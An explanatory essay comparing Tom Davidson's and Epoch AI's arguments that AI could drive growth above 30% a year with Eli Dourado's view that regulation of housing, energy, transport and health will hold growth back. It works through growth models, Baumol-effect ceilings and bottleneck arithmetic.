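# Eli Dourado and the Case for Explosive Growth from AI: Davidson's Report, Epoch AI's Review and the Dispute over Bottlenecks

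## The 2021 report that said AI could make growth explode

In the debate over AI, explosive growth means world output growing by more than about 30% a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), Tom Davidson argued that AI able to replace human labor could plausibly cause this before 2100. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI made a similar case in 2023. The economist Eli Dourado thinks better AI may barely raise productivity, because regulation and politics, not a lack of technology, hold back the largest industries.

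The dispute is about growth in gross world product (GWP), the total output of the world economy in a year. GWP has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it every 20 to 30 years, but at 30% it would double every two to three. Davidson's plain-language summary, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), gives the example of electrifying British and American factories and homes, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the speed.

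Davidson wrote the report for Open Philanthropy, a funder now called Coefficient Giving. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80% chance that AI would drive economic growth of 20–30% a year by 2100, and he wanted to know whether economics gave strong grounds to dismiss such a forecast. He concluded that it did not, which is a weaker claim than predicting explosive growth. He answers most objections by arguing that they make explosive growth less likely but don't rule it out.

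### The loop that broke around 1880

Growth has sped up before. On the shaky estimates Davidson uses, world growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3% a year, and only a few hundred to rise from 0.3% to 3%. One family of growth theories explains this with a feedback loop in which more output fed more people, more people had more ideas, and those ideas, such as a better plow or a habit that prevents disease, raised output again.

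The loop needs inputs that grow when output is reinvested, which economists call accumulable. Machines have always been accumulable. People were too until the late nineteenth century, because extra food meant more surviving children. From about 1880, richer families in the leading economies began having fewer children. Extra output then made people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer fed back into growth through population. Since 1900, output per head in those economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year, as one would expect from the theory.

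Some evidence for this history comes from Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had been isolated from one another for about 10,000 years. He found that their levels of technology in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their starting populations. The fit is striking, but it rests on only five data points. Most papers on very long-run growth describe a single jump around the industrial revolution rather than a smooth acceleration, and the ancient data are too poor to settle which is right. Davidson acknowledges this but still thinks the loop mattered.

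Davidson also doesn't rely on extrapolating from past growth. His colleague David Roodman fitted a model of the loop to GWP since 10,000 BCE, and its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, without any assumption about AI. But in the model, population still rises with output, which stopped being true around 1880. Davidson's case for explosive growth therefore depends on AI restoring the loop.

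### What changes when machines count as labor

The standard textbook formula for output is

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

where Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers) and L is labor. A is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of labor and capital combined, which growth economists often treat as the level of technology. It is also Dourado's preferred measure of progress. The exponent a is capital's share of income, about 0.4 in the data Davidson uses.

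Doubling both K and L makes output A·(2K)^a·(2L)^(1−a), which is 2^a·2^(1−a)·Y, or 2Y. A second set of factories with a second set of workers makes a second set of goods. Nobody has to invent the technology again, because any number of factories can use one design. But twice as many people also means twice as many researchers, so A rises too, and doubling all inputs more than doubles output. Economists call this increasing returns. If every input can also be accumulated, each round of growth makes the next one larger, and the growth rate rises.

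The process weakens if labor is fixed. When a is 0.4, doubling capital alone raises output by only 32%. Davidson uses laptops as an example. The first billion good laptops help a great deal, but after ten billion there is nobody left to use the next one. If AI systems can use the laptops, total labor is human labor plus AI labor. Output can then buy more AI labor, so L can accumulate again.

One worry is that ideas keep getting harder to find, so that research stalls however many AI researchers there are. An appendix to Davidson's report gives a condition for growth to accelerate anyway. Suppose technology improves by 1%. With labor fixed, the economy can in time support 1/(1−a)% more capital. If capital has the exponent b in research, that capital adds b/(1−a)% to research effort. But an estimate by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues from US data implies that after each 1% gain in technology,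 keeping up the same pace of progress takes about 3% more research effort. So without extra people, growth accelerates only if b/(1−a) is above 3.

With capital's share at 0.4 in both production and research, the ratio is 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. That is nowhere near enough, which fits the absence of any acceleration in the last century. Let machines do all the work, and leave a tenth of the weight to land and natural resources that nobody can make more of, and the ratio becomes 0.9/0.1, or 9. Research could get harder three times as fast as Bloom and colleagues estimate before the result failed. (The tipping point is a capital share of 0.75.)

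So in these models, explosive growth doesn't depend on the finer details, provided AI replaces labor both in making goods and in research. Replacing it in only one of the two may not be enough. The clearest case is full automation, in which AI and robots can do essentially every task that people now do for pay. Davidson thinks less capable AI would be enough if it sped up automation across a very wide range of production, research and the adoption of new technology. In an older model by the economist Robin Hanson, growth rises from 4.3% a year to 45% when computers take over all labor.

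The models' omissions matter as much for this dispute. When Davidson asks what level of AI would be enough for explosive growth, he sets aside any limit that isn't in the equations, and gives regulation as an example.

### His odds, and the view that growth will stay where it is

In the report's conclusion Davidson commits himself only to a probability above 10% for explosive growth this century. An appendix gives his actual best guesses, which concern growth of GWP per head:

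| Outcome before 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Explosive: above 30% a year for more than ten years | about 30% |
| Faster, but not explosive: above 5% for more than twenty years | about 8% |
| Steady: roughly 1.5–5% | about 25% |
| Slower: below about 1.5% | about 40% |

He rounded the figures, so they don't add up to 100%. He also warns that on a different day he might have said 15% or 60% for the top row. The central figure in the plain-language summary is about 25%.

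Davidson's 30% comes mainly from multiplying three probabilities. He gave a 45% chance that a "virtual worker", an AI that can do any job a top human could do remotely, would arrive by 2080. He gave an 80% chance that such AI would have a strong tendency to produce explosive growth, and a 75% chance that no unforeseen bottleneck would stop it. A bottleneck here is a task, input or permission that output needs and that AI does not make more plentiful. The product is 27%, and a small allowance for explosive growth without AI brings the total to just under 30%.

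The 45% is a 2021 guess about the pace of AI research and is now the most outdated of the numbers. Dourado disputes the 75%, and Davidson admits of that estimate, "I have done very little research on this question." Davidson lists regulation first among the possible bottlenecks, followed by mining and moving materials, slow experiments, and the time people need to adjust. He counters that removing them would bring huge rewards, that large economies have already grown 10% a year while catching up, and that people already run firms growing at 30%. These arguments suggest that 30% growth may be possible, but they give little evidence about how likely a government is to allow it.

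The rival view, which Davidson calls the standard story, is that growth will stay near its recent rate. Most models economists use to project output to 2100 assume that technology will keep improving at its post-1900 pace, and he objects that this settles the question in advance. He finds expert opinion harder to dismiss. In the best survey he could find, from 2018, the average forecast was for growth of 2.1% a year per head, and all the experts thought it 90% likely that average growth would stay below 5%. He discounts the survey somewhat because the respondents rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10, saw data only for 1900–2000, and weren't asked about extreme outcomes.

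His larger disagreement with the standard story is that he finds steady growth hard to explain. In the theory he trusts most, incomes have grown steadily because the number of researchers has grown exponentially. UN projections show population growth slowing, so without powerful AI, income growth should slow too, which is why the bottom row of the table is the largest.

Davidson takes seriously one piece of contrary evidence, a set of seven tests that the economist William Nordhaus devised to see whether information technology was driving the US economy toward explosive growth. Five came out negative, and the other two pointed to a date around 2100. Because of these results, Davidson lowered his odds of explosive growth before 2040, but not his odds for the second half of the century.

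### The Baumol effect and the ceiling it sets

The textbook formula treats output as a single good, but real economies produce many goods and services, and productivity grows faster in some than in others. In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that sectors with slow productivity growth take a rising share of spending and so hold back overall growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones built this "Baumol effect" into a model of automation in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Davidson's report has to answer their objection that slow sectors could hold back growth even as AI automates others.

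How hard the effect bites depends on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily one good or input can replace another. Take two goods. AI makes X plentiful and does nothing for Z. Measure each relative to its starting level, so that everything begins at 1, and let s be the share of spending that goes to Z at the start. Total output is

Y = [(1−s)·X^ρ + s·Z^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ

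At an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1, and with Z held at 1 the formula reduces to Y = 1/[(1−s)/X + s]. As X grows without limit, the first term in the brackets approaches zero and Y approaches 1/s. If Z starts at a fifth of spending, total output can therefore rise to at most five times its starting level. Most of the gain comes early. A tenfold rise in X multiplies output by 3.6, while the next tenfold rise adds only another 35%, at which point Z accounts for 96% of spending.

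The ceiling is very sensitive to σ.

| Starting share of Z | Ceiling at σ = 0.5 | Ceiling at σ = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 10% | 10 times | 100 times |

Output has a ceiling only when σ is below 1. Above 1, it can grow without limit from the plentiful good alone. Davidson's definition of explosive growth, 30% a year, would multiply output about 14 times in ten years. With σ at 0.5, the ceiling is that high only if the goods AI cannot help with start below about 7% of spending. With σ at two-thirds, they must start below about 27%. Any growth in Z would loosen these limits.

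Aghion and colleagues use the same formula but replace the two goods with a long list of tasks and set σ below 1, which makes every task essential. In one of their simulations, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth stays steady and labor still earns about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to people are the scarce ones. This is a good explanation of why two centuries of automation have not made growth explode.

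The same model changes character if nothing is left over. With every task in goods production automated, output becomes Y = A·K, and growth rises without limit as technology improves. Davidson and the three economists agree about this. (The elasticity that has to exceed 1 in Davidson's models is the one between capital and labor. The elasticity between tasks can stay low, so long as machines can do all of them.)

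Even full automation may not remove bottlenecks. Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved modestly and face physical limits. Growth then depends on "what is essential but hard to improve", whether people or machines perform the task.

Davidson accepts that a few stubborn tasks could prevent explosive growth, but gives reasons why they might not. Firms can redesign their work to avoid a task. Some people will always prefer a human carer or priest, but a group without that preference could grow explosively on its own. He also finds it odd that, if some essential task is close to a hard physical limit, none has yet stopped TFP from rising. And growth could be very fast before the economy reaches a ceiling. The arithmetic above supports this last point for a few years, but for a decade or more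 only if the stubborn part of the economy starts small or the elasticity is not far below 1.

### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones, one of the three economists behind that model, reviewed the final version of Davidson's report. He found it balanced and clear, and thought 30% growth very unlikely.

Davidson cites as precedent the fact that growth has risen tenfold before. Jones replied that the ratio depends entirely on the ancient growth rate one picks, and is infinite if growth was once zero. He argued that history robustly shows a gain of about three percentage points, never one of thirty. Davidson conceded some of this, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth, and would have been wrong. His answer seems right, but it shows only that the lack of precedent isn't decisive, and gives no positive reason to expect 30% growth.

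Jones then asked what 30% annual growth would involve. Sustained for 25 years, it would make people about 1,000 times richer. American incomes today are only about 100 times the level needed to survive. Productivity would double every two and a half years, and each doubling would almost certainly require new capital equipment. Replacing the horse with the airplane required airports, supply chains and pilots, and the next step would replace those too. Their owners and workers would try to block it. Adding machines also doesn't always help. More self-driving cars do not shorten a journey, and may lengthen it by causing congestion.

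Davidson answered that a lot of growth needs little new equipment. Some people already consume $1 million worth of goods and services a year, against a world average of about $10,000. Bringing everyone up to that level would be a hundredfold rise, which would take 18 years at 30% annual growth. AI systems could supply expert medicine, law, teaching and business advice in any quantity, and could guide less skilled workers through practical jobs. Jones objected that poor countries mostly fail to use existing technology, for reasons such as corruption and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would fix those. Davidson replied that a shortage of skills also partly explains this failure, and that AI could supply skills directly.

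On services, Jones and Davidson ended up disagreeing about the value of an elasticity. Jones calculated that if AI did half of all tasks with infinite productivity, income per head would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of two-thirds, got a fourfold rise. Both calculations can be correct, because Jones's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.37 in the two-good formula with equal starting shares. Neither offered evidence for one value over the other, and growth of 30% a year would reach even the fourfold limit in a little over five years. They were closer on duration. Jones allowed that a limited spell of 30% growth, such as a decade, was more plausible than a sustained one, and Davidson agreed that such growth becomes less plausible the longer it lasts.

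The remaining objection was political. Jones expected doctors, lawyers and public-sector unions to resist replacement. If the law required a human for part of a job, that part would become the bottleneck. Davidson agreed that this "could delay things significantly", but not that it could prevent explosive growth permanently. If a single region let AI and robots automate its economy, it would grow explosively, and others would either copy it or become a small part of the world economy. The delay could be long. A country with 1% of world output, growing at 30% a year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, would need about 20 years to reach half the total. It would also have to get materials, energy and room to build without meeting the same kind of resistance.

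## Why Dourado expects large industries to hold growth back

Eli Dourado's main objection is resistance from doctors, lawyers and unions, which Benjamin Jones raised as one objection among several. Dourado is an economist who heads strategic investments at the Astera Institute, a foundation that funds science and technology. He previously worked at several policy institutes and at Boom, a company trying to bring back supersonic airliners. He is fairly optimistic about inventions. On the Charter Cities Institute's *Charter Cities Podcast*, he described a possible "Roaring 20s", a productivity boom that would outlast the rebound from the pandemic.

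Dourado judges progress by total factor productivity (TFP) rather than total output. He told City Journal (2024) that output would rise if everyone worked twice as many hours, but people would have less leisure. In *Abundance and collapse, with Eli Dourado* (Lindsey 2024), he put American TFP growth at about 2% a year from 1920 to 1973 and about 0.3% a year since 2005.

Flat TFP doesn't strictly rule out explosive growth. If AI did all the work, an economy could grow explosively just by building more machines. But the obstacles Dourado describes would hold back output as well as TFP, because more construction robots don't help if a town forbids new apartment buildings.

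### Adding up the economy one industry at a time

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In his January 2023 essay *Heretical thoughts on AI*, Dourado pointed out that the joke still applies. The commercial Internet and the smartphone have arrived since then, and Dourado can't imagine doing his job without them. Yet TFP grew quickly only from 1995 to 2005, which he thinks may have had more to do with the opening of China's economy. He concludes that a technology can transform daily life while doing little for productivity, so finding a tool useful is poor evidence that it will raise productivity.

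The history is weaker evidence than Dourado suggests, because nobody knows how fast TFP would have grown without computers. It also concerns computers that people had to operate, while Davidson's argument is about machines that replace people.

Dourado's method is more persuasive than his analogy. He goes through the economy industry by industry, asks what limits productivity in each and whether AI would change that, and then adds up the effects. Only large industries can change the total much, so he starts with four of them.

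Dourado attributes high housing costs in big cities mainly to land-use policy, which people settle at local meetings. He had expected the Internet to end real estate agents' hold on home sales, but in 2023 they still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes. He also doubts that an approach as capital-intensive as construction robots will work.

Energy technology is hard to deploy in the United States, where anyone who wants to build a solar farm, a nuclear plant or a transmission line faces years of permits, public opposition and lawsuits. AI could help find new battery materials or design better turbines, but the projects would still face the same delays. Dourado later told City Journal that the rules also slow learning. SpaceX started its Starship program with a crude test vehicle that hopped a short way and landed, but a nuclear company can't build a rough $5 million reactor in the desert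 to try out an idea, because it needs a full license first.

Transportation has very high subway costs and make-work rules, such as the minimum crews on freight trains that the Biden administration defended. Supersonic flight over land had been illegal for 50 years when Dourado wrote. He credits smartphones with making ride-sharing possible, but thinks transportation's larger problems have nothing to do with digital technology.

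Dourado sees the most room for AI in health, and also the most frustration. Replacing an operation with a few pills is a clear gain in productivity, so cheaper drug development would be very valuable. But he cites a figure from the medical news site STAT that the cost of a clinical trial has risen from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and he blames most of the rise on dysfunction in the industry. He told Lindsey that finding promising molecules "is not the current bottleneck in drug development."

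Media, where nobody needs a permit to publish, was the only industry Dourado was sure AI would disrupt. But it makes up only about 2% of world GDP, and people may already have nearly all the content they can use. He guesses he has a million times more content available than he had as a child in Portugal in the 1980s, and doubts another millionfold increase would change his life.

Dourado admits he has misjudged technology before. As a teenager he streamed a surfing clip over a dial-up modem, got about one frame per second, and concluded that online video would never work. He adds that he would have been right to predict that it would not meaningfully raise economic growth.

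### Baumol's argument and Dourado's own

Part of the essay's argument is Baumol's, though the essay doesn't name him. If AI improves only small industries, or industries whose products people already have plenty of, the large, slow industries determine how fast the economy grows. In *Eli Dourado AMA* (Dourado 2023), an online question-and-answer session later that month, Dourado added that slow industries grow as a share of GDP, again without naming Baumol. In 2024 he told Lindsey that the Baumol effect "is real".

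The other part, about why these industries are slow, is Dourado's own. Baumol's classic example is a live string quartet, which needs as many players and as many minutes as it did two centuries ago. Dourado instead blames rules and the people with the power to say no. His best argument compares countries. Much the same ideas are available everywhere, yet productivity differs enormously between countries, and most economists attribute this to institutions. When an industry gets less productive over time, though, many of the same economists say that ideas have become harder to find. Dourado thinks institutions should be the explanation in both cases. Measured productivity in American construction and hospitals has fallen, even though builders and doctors still know what they knew before.

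This directly challenges Davidson's models, in which more researchers mean better technology and a higher A. Dourado treats A as the joint product of ideas and institutions, so many new ideas could leave it almost unchanged. The comparison between countries shows that bad institutions can keep productivity low, but it doesn't show that new technology does nothing where institutions stay the same. Vaccines and mobile phones, for example, have spread through many badly governed countries.

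Technical and legal obstacles might also end in different ways. A capable enough AI might learn any task that is slow for technical reasons, and full automation assumes that it would, but it can't issue building permits. A government can lift a legal obstacle very quickly, though. During the pandemic, American patients could see doctors by video across state lines, but the old restrictions later came back.

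The two-good formula gives an estimate of the Baumol effect. For an elasticity of 0.5, it limits output to 1/s times its starting level, where s is the share of the economy that AI does not improve. If AI removes the limits on media production alone, s is 0.98 and the ceiling is 1.02, a one-time gain of at most 2%.

Suppose AI frees everything except Dourado's four industries. Dourado puts housing at 15–18% of American GDP. Health care is about as large, and energy and transportation are smaller, so 40% is a reasonable round figure for all four. That leaves 60% of the economy free and puts the ceiling at 2.5.

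| What AI frees | Ceiling on output | Growth if it takes 20 years | Growth if it takes 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media only (2%) | 1.02 times | 0.1% a year | 0.5% a year |
| All but the four industries (60%) | 2.5 times | 4.7% a year | 26% a year |
| All but a fifth of the economy (80%) | 5 times | 8.4% a year | 50% a year |

A ceiling on output doesn't limit how fast the economy reaches it. The last column shows an extreme case, because output approaches the ceiling only as productivity in the free sectors grows without limit. A tenfold productivity gain in 60% of the economy would multiply output by about 2.2.

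The middle row rules out a decade of 30% growth, which would raise output to about 14 times its starting level. It also weakens Dourado's conclusion that stagnation will continue "no matter how good AI models get". Even with his four industries completely stuck, growth of 4.7% a year for 20 years would be more than twice the rate of his golden age.

Growth stagnates only if the rest of the economy also faces obstacles or if the elasticity is lower. At 0.3, the ceiling in the middle row falls to about 1.5 times. Dourado may be right about either, but his essay doesn't discuss manufacturing, retail, finance, education or government. Charles Jones, who worked on the automation model with Aghion, gives him some support. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) argues that growth won't accelerate until machines have taken over the vast majority of the "weak links", the tasks that limit all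 the others.

### What he has said since

In the same question-and-answer session, a reader asked Dourado to choose between two magic buttons. One would create ideal laws and regulations for progress overnight. The other would deliver huge breakthroughs, including working fusion, a cure for aging and benevolent AI, but leave today's rules in place. Dourado chose the breakthroughs. He reasoned that nanotechnology would advance quickly because it has no regulator, that AI would also advance quickly, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would approve the cures within several years. He thought the choice was close, since good policy might be worth ten or more years of breakthroughs.

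That is hard to reconcile with the essay unless he had a much weaker kind of AI in mind there, which he probably did. He told another reader that there was "no real cognition going on inside ChatGPT" and that matching the human brain would take a couple of decades. So he and Davidson were partly talking about different kinds of AI. His low opinion of language models now looks mistaken, but his argument about permits doesn't depend on it.

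In *Eli Dourado*, a 2023 episode of the podcast *Narratives*, Jarvis asked Dourado how people would look back on language models in five years. Dourado expected them to change media and advertising a good deal, but thought their effect on large physical industries would "probably" be minimal. He said he had "been burned before" when he expected the web to transform the economy. He thought AI could bring huge benefits in medicine, but that using it properly would probably be illegal for a time.

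He also proposed layoffs as a test of whether AI is raising productivity. Word processors let firms do without typing pools, and until AI leads to similar layoffs, he said, "we're not really getting more productive". The test is a useful check on companies that count meeting summaries as progress, but it is too strict, because a firm that produces twice as much with the same staff has also become more productive.

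By 2024 Dourado sounded more optimistic about health. He told Lindsey that it was the biggest opportunity for AI, which could answer patients' questions, take over paperwork and replace many doctors. But he doubted that the country would allow it, because restricting supply props up doctors' pay. His interview with City Journal that December was mostly about permits, energy and aircraft. The Generalist's podcast episode *Reviving Forgotten Technologies* (August 2025) covers "why AI might not automatically solve our productivity problems". This is his most recent known statement on the subject, and his position is the same as in 2023.

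His remedies haven't changed much either. They include freer land use, cheaper clinical trials, more immigration and an end to make-work rules. He would also abolish the National Environmental Policy Act, which makes federal agencies study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Dourado prefers small provisions that nobody will fight over, such as exempting geothermal drilling from review in the way oil and gas drilling already is. None of this is specific to AI, but he sees one way AI might help politically. If unregulated industries become visibly more productive, people may notice what is holding back the rest.

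### Could chips do it alone?

Peter McCluskey, an investor and blogger, replied to the essay that the chip industry could become large enough to speed up the whole economy by itself, even if productivity stayed flat in all the big industries Dourado names. He argued that AI would create enormous demand for computer chips to run assistants, therapists and entertainment. He calculated that the chip industry would reach the necessary size around 2040 if it grew 30% a year, or around 2030 if it doubled every year. It would need much more electricity, and he thought solar power and batteries were improving fast enough to supply it. If the United States blocked the necessary construction, he expected China to take the lead.

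Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, kept to the faster schedule for a time, more than doubling its revenue in both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025. The chip industry as a whole is closer to the slower schedule. Deloitte's *semiconductor industry outlook* put the industry's growth at 22% in 2025 and projected 26% for 2026, which would bring annual sales to $975 billion. That is about 0.8% of world output, so a year of 26% growth adds a little under 0.2 percentage points to world growth. For chips to add 3 points, which would double the recent rate of world growth, the industry would have to reach a tenth of the world economy while still growing 30% a year. That would take about eleven years from 2026, so McCluskey's date of 2040 is arithmetically plausible.

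But much of the current growth comes from higher prices. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider* names price rises as the main driver of the market and puts growth at only 11% in constant terms. At that pace chips wouldn't add 3 points until the 2070s. Steep price rises also suggest that chips are scarce, as one would expect of a bottleneck. In McCluskey's favor, chipmaking has lately grown as a share of spending, whereas in Baumol's account industries with fast productivity growth shrink. That growth will last only if people keep wanting more of what the chips produce, and Dourado's remark about a millionfold increase in content is a reason to doubt that they will. Chips are also useless without buildings and electricity, and in the United States both face the permits and local opposition that Dourado describes.

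## Epoch AI's 2023 review and its answers on regulation and capital

Eight months after Dourado's essay, two researchers at Epoch AI published *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu 2023), a long review of the objections to explosive growth, starting with regulation. They build on Davidson's report and try to estimate how much growth each objection would still allow and how likely it is to keep growth below 30%.

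The review doesn't cite Dourado, and Dourado mentioned neither Davidson nor Epoch AI in his question-and-answer session. No direct exchange between the two sides is known. The review is not fully independent of Davidson's report, since Open Philanthropy supported both and Davidson gave feedback on the review.

Erdil and Besiroglu count growth as explosive if GWP ends a single year at least 30% above its previous peak. Davidson's best guesses concern growth that lasts more than ten years, so a short burst could meet Erdil and Besiroglu's criterion but not his.

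### Three ways to reach 30% growth

Their main argument is Davidson's feedback loop, with a simpler condition for growth to accelerate:

r + d > 1

Here d measures the returns to accumulable inputs such as machines and AI workers. Doubling them all doubles output if d is 1 and less than doubles it if d is lower. The return to research, r, is the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1%.

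Suppose output rises by 1% and the economy reinvests the same share of it as before. Research spending rises by 1%, which improves technology by r%. The stock of machines and AI workers also rises by 1%, which adds d% to output. Output therefore rises by a further r + d percent, and the loop speeds up if that is more than 1%.

The US data of Bloom and colleagues imply that r is about 0.32, so d must be above 0.68. If land and other fixed resources keep a tenth of the weight in production, d is 0.9 and each 1% rise in output leads to another of 1.22%. After ten rounds the increases are seven times as large as at the start. If fixed resources matter more and d is only 0.6, each 1% leads to just 0.92%, and after ten rounds the increases have shrunk by more than half. (Davidson's tipping point was 0.75 because fixed inputs also hold back research in his model.)

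Estimates for today's economies put d close to 1, well above the threshold. But Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that these estimates may not apply to an economy that has run short of something else.

They next argue that an economy could grow explosively without any new technology, just by building more AI workers, if those workers are cheap enough. Using US figures for output, workers and capital, they calculate that growth exceeds 30% a year when an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × s^(10/7), where s is the share of output the economy saves and invests. They estimate that enough computing power to match a human brain would cost about $15,000. At that price, the economy would need to save 20% of its output to reach 30% growth, which is a normal savings rate for a rich country.

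The result depends heavily on a very uncertain estimate of how much computation a brain does. If the true figure is ten times higher, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produces. The calculation also leaves out robot bodies and assumes equipment wears out slowly. On the other hand, it ignores the falling price of computing, which at the rate they cite would drop tenfold in a little over eight years.

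The third argument matters most for Dourado's case because it doesn't assume full automation. Even if AI never takes over some tasks, automating the rest could produce a one-time gain in output large enough to count as explosive growth if it came quickly. With an elasticity of one-third, which Erdil and Besiroglu consider pessimistic, automating 75% of tasks could multiply output by 8, and automating 90% could multiply it by 32.

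These multiples assume that workers who lose their tasks to AI can move into the tasks that remain. If a quarter of tasks remain, four times as many people can work on each. The review also gives a formula for output when nobody moves, and the results are far smaller:

| Share of tasks AI can't do | Ceiling if workers move | Ceiling if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32 times | 3.2 times |
| 25% | 8 times | 2 times |
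| 40% | 4 times | 1.6 times |

Dourado's four industries make up about 40% of the American economy. The right-hand column is more accurate for much of these industries, because extra builders can't put up apartments that a town has forbidden. A doubling of output would also amount to less than three years of 30% growth. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves call this argument shakier than the other two.

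### Rules about AI and rules about everything else

Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine objections. Besides regulation, slow automation and scarce inputs, they consider AI that is too unreliable to deploy, research that is harder than expected, and growth that official statistics miss. The others are people's preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier technologies to speed up growth, and the limits of physics. They rate each objection "unlikely" (a 10–33% chance on their scale) or "very unlikely" to block explosive growth.

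They rate regulation "unlikely" to prevent explosive growth. They concede that governments could restrict AI, since training the best models takes huge data centers, which are hard to hide. A government could limit large training runs, restrict the use of copyrighted data, or forbid AI to work unsupervised in courts and hospitals. But rival countries would want AI's military and economic advantages. Better algorithms also keep reducing the computation needed for a given result (by half every 9 to 16 months in computer vision, according to estimates they cite), so enforcement would require more and more surveillance. They expect regulation to resemble nuclear arms control, an imperfect system that has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

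The review's historical example is Britain, which banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers from the 1780s to the 1840s to keep its industrial technology at home. Smugglers got both out anyway. In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Tamay Besiroglu on Explosive Growth from AI*, Besiroglu added that officials had restricted textile machines but forgotten the tools for making them. He also thinks nuclear power, which regulation did hold back, is a poor comparison because the reward for automating labor is much larger. Labor receives 65–70% of world income, while energy receives only about 5%. He guessed that regulation might delay explosive growth by several years.

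This is a reasonable answer to someone who expects governments to ban powerful AI, but Dourado's argument is about zoning, environmental review and clinical trials. These rules existed before AI, and enforcing them takes no global agreement or surveillance. A company can't hide the construction of a subway the way it might hide the training of a model. The British example shows that useful technology crosses borders, but it is little evidence about whether a country that has the technology will let people build with it.

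Large rewards are also less likely to overcome regulation in Dourado's industries. Cheaper housing would be worth a great deal, but people who would like to move to a town can't vote there. Some economists estimate that open borders could double world output, yet no rich country has opened its borders. Erdil and Besiroglu could reply that full automation would be worth far more than either. They note that few past technologies have been that valuable, and they leave open whether societies often block such innovations for decades. Their 10–33% estimate is therefore a judgment based on very little data.

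Competition between countries is the better argument. Erdil and Besiroglu think institutions will affect which countries grow explosively first, much as they affected which countries industrialized first. Dourado's evidence is almost all American, so it is more useful for forecasting American growth than world growth. But one permissive country might not be enough to make world growth explosive at first. If a country with a sixth of world output, roughly China's share, grew by 30% a year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, world output would initially grow by only 7.5% a year.

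### The last tasks to automate

Some tasks may need far more computation or data than others, and general-purpose robots may be especially hard to build. AI could then raise output enormously, but too slowly for the growth to count as explosive. Erdil and Besiroglu give the example of a 10,000-fold rise in output spread evenly over 80 years, or about 12% a year.

They think a delay that long is implausible. The largest gap they consider plausible is a factor of 10 billion in training computation between AI that noticeably affects the economy and AI that can automate all of it. Better chips, better software and more spending would close that gap in 30 to 40 years at the slowest. The same 10,000-fold rise would average 26% a year over 40 years, or 36% a year over 30.

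They also point out that a steady pace of automation doesn't produce steady growth. When tasks depend on one another, automating the last few raises output the most because it removes the final bottlenecks. In the left-hand column of ceilings above, automating the first 60% of tasks multiplies output by four, and going from 60% to 90% multiplies it by another eight. A long period of slow growth could therefore be followed by very fast growth. They again conclude that this objection is "unlikely" to block explosive growth.

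This reply assumes full or nearly full automation. If the law reserves the last tasks for people, or if projects have to wait for permits no matter who does the work, the final burst of growth may never come. Dourado's argument then becomes stronger as AI improves, because more of the possible gain depends on removing the remaining legal obstacles.

Erdil and Besiroglu nearly concede this when they discuss unreliable AI. They find it "quite plausible" that explosive growth would not happen if people had to keep doing about a quarter of tasks for safety reasons and the elasticity were about one-third, though they consider both numbers unfavorable. The industries Dourado discusses make up more than a quarter of the American economy, but many tasks in them, such as billing or reading scans, don't need a permit for each project.

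### Land, energy and time to build

An economy with unlimited AI workers could still run short of something it can't quickly make more of. Erdil and Besiroglu begin by roughly estimating the chance of this from history. After the agricultural era, growth sped up by a factor of about 30 before population stopped keeping pace with output. If a new bottleneck appears about once in every 30-fold acceleration, there is a 40% chance of meeting one before growth speeds up another tenfold.

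They find no convincing case that scarce inputs would be a bottleneck. Towns and cities cover about 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land, and the sunlight reaching the earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use. Even without efficiency gains, output could therefore grow nearly a hundredfold, which would take almost 18 years at 30% a year. They call it "unlikely" that scarce inputs will block explosive growth and put the chance well below 40%.

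These figures show that the planet has room, which Dourado never disputed. American cities have plenty of space above their existing buildings, and the United States has plenty of sunny land, but he says permission to use them is scarce.

Machines and buildings also take time to put in place. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that China briefly grew by 15% a year while catching up, so explosive growth would require only twice the fastest rate already seen, with AI to help. They also model the delay between saving money and having a working factory. Their equation simplifies to

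g + T·g² = g₀

where g₀ is the growth rate with no delay, T is the average delay in years, and g is the growth rate that results. They think T is probably a few years and conclude that the effect "can be safely ignored."

That seems too quick. In their own example, the delay cuts growth to about 62% of what it would have been, which turns 30% into less than 19%. An economy that would grow by 60% a year with no delay would grow by 30% with an average delay of three years and four months, and by 20% if permits and lawsuits stretched the delay to ten years. Growth of 20% would still be extraordinary, but these delays alone could keep a fully automated economy below the 30% threshold.

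### How the odds add up

Several unlikely obstacles can together make explosive growth much less likely. If regulation, slow automation and scarce inputs each had an independent 20% chance of blocking it, the chance that at least one would do so would be almost 50%. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that these chances aren't independent, because AI capable of getting around one bottleneck could probably get around the others. This is plausible for materials, robots and experiments, but less so for planning boards, which can refuse permission however capable the AI is.

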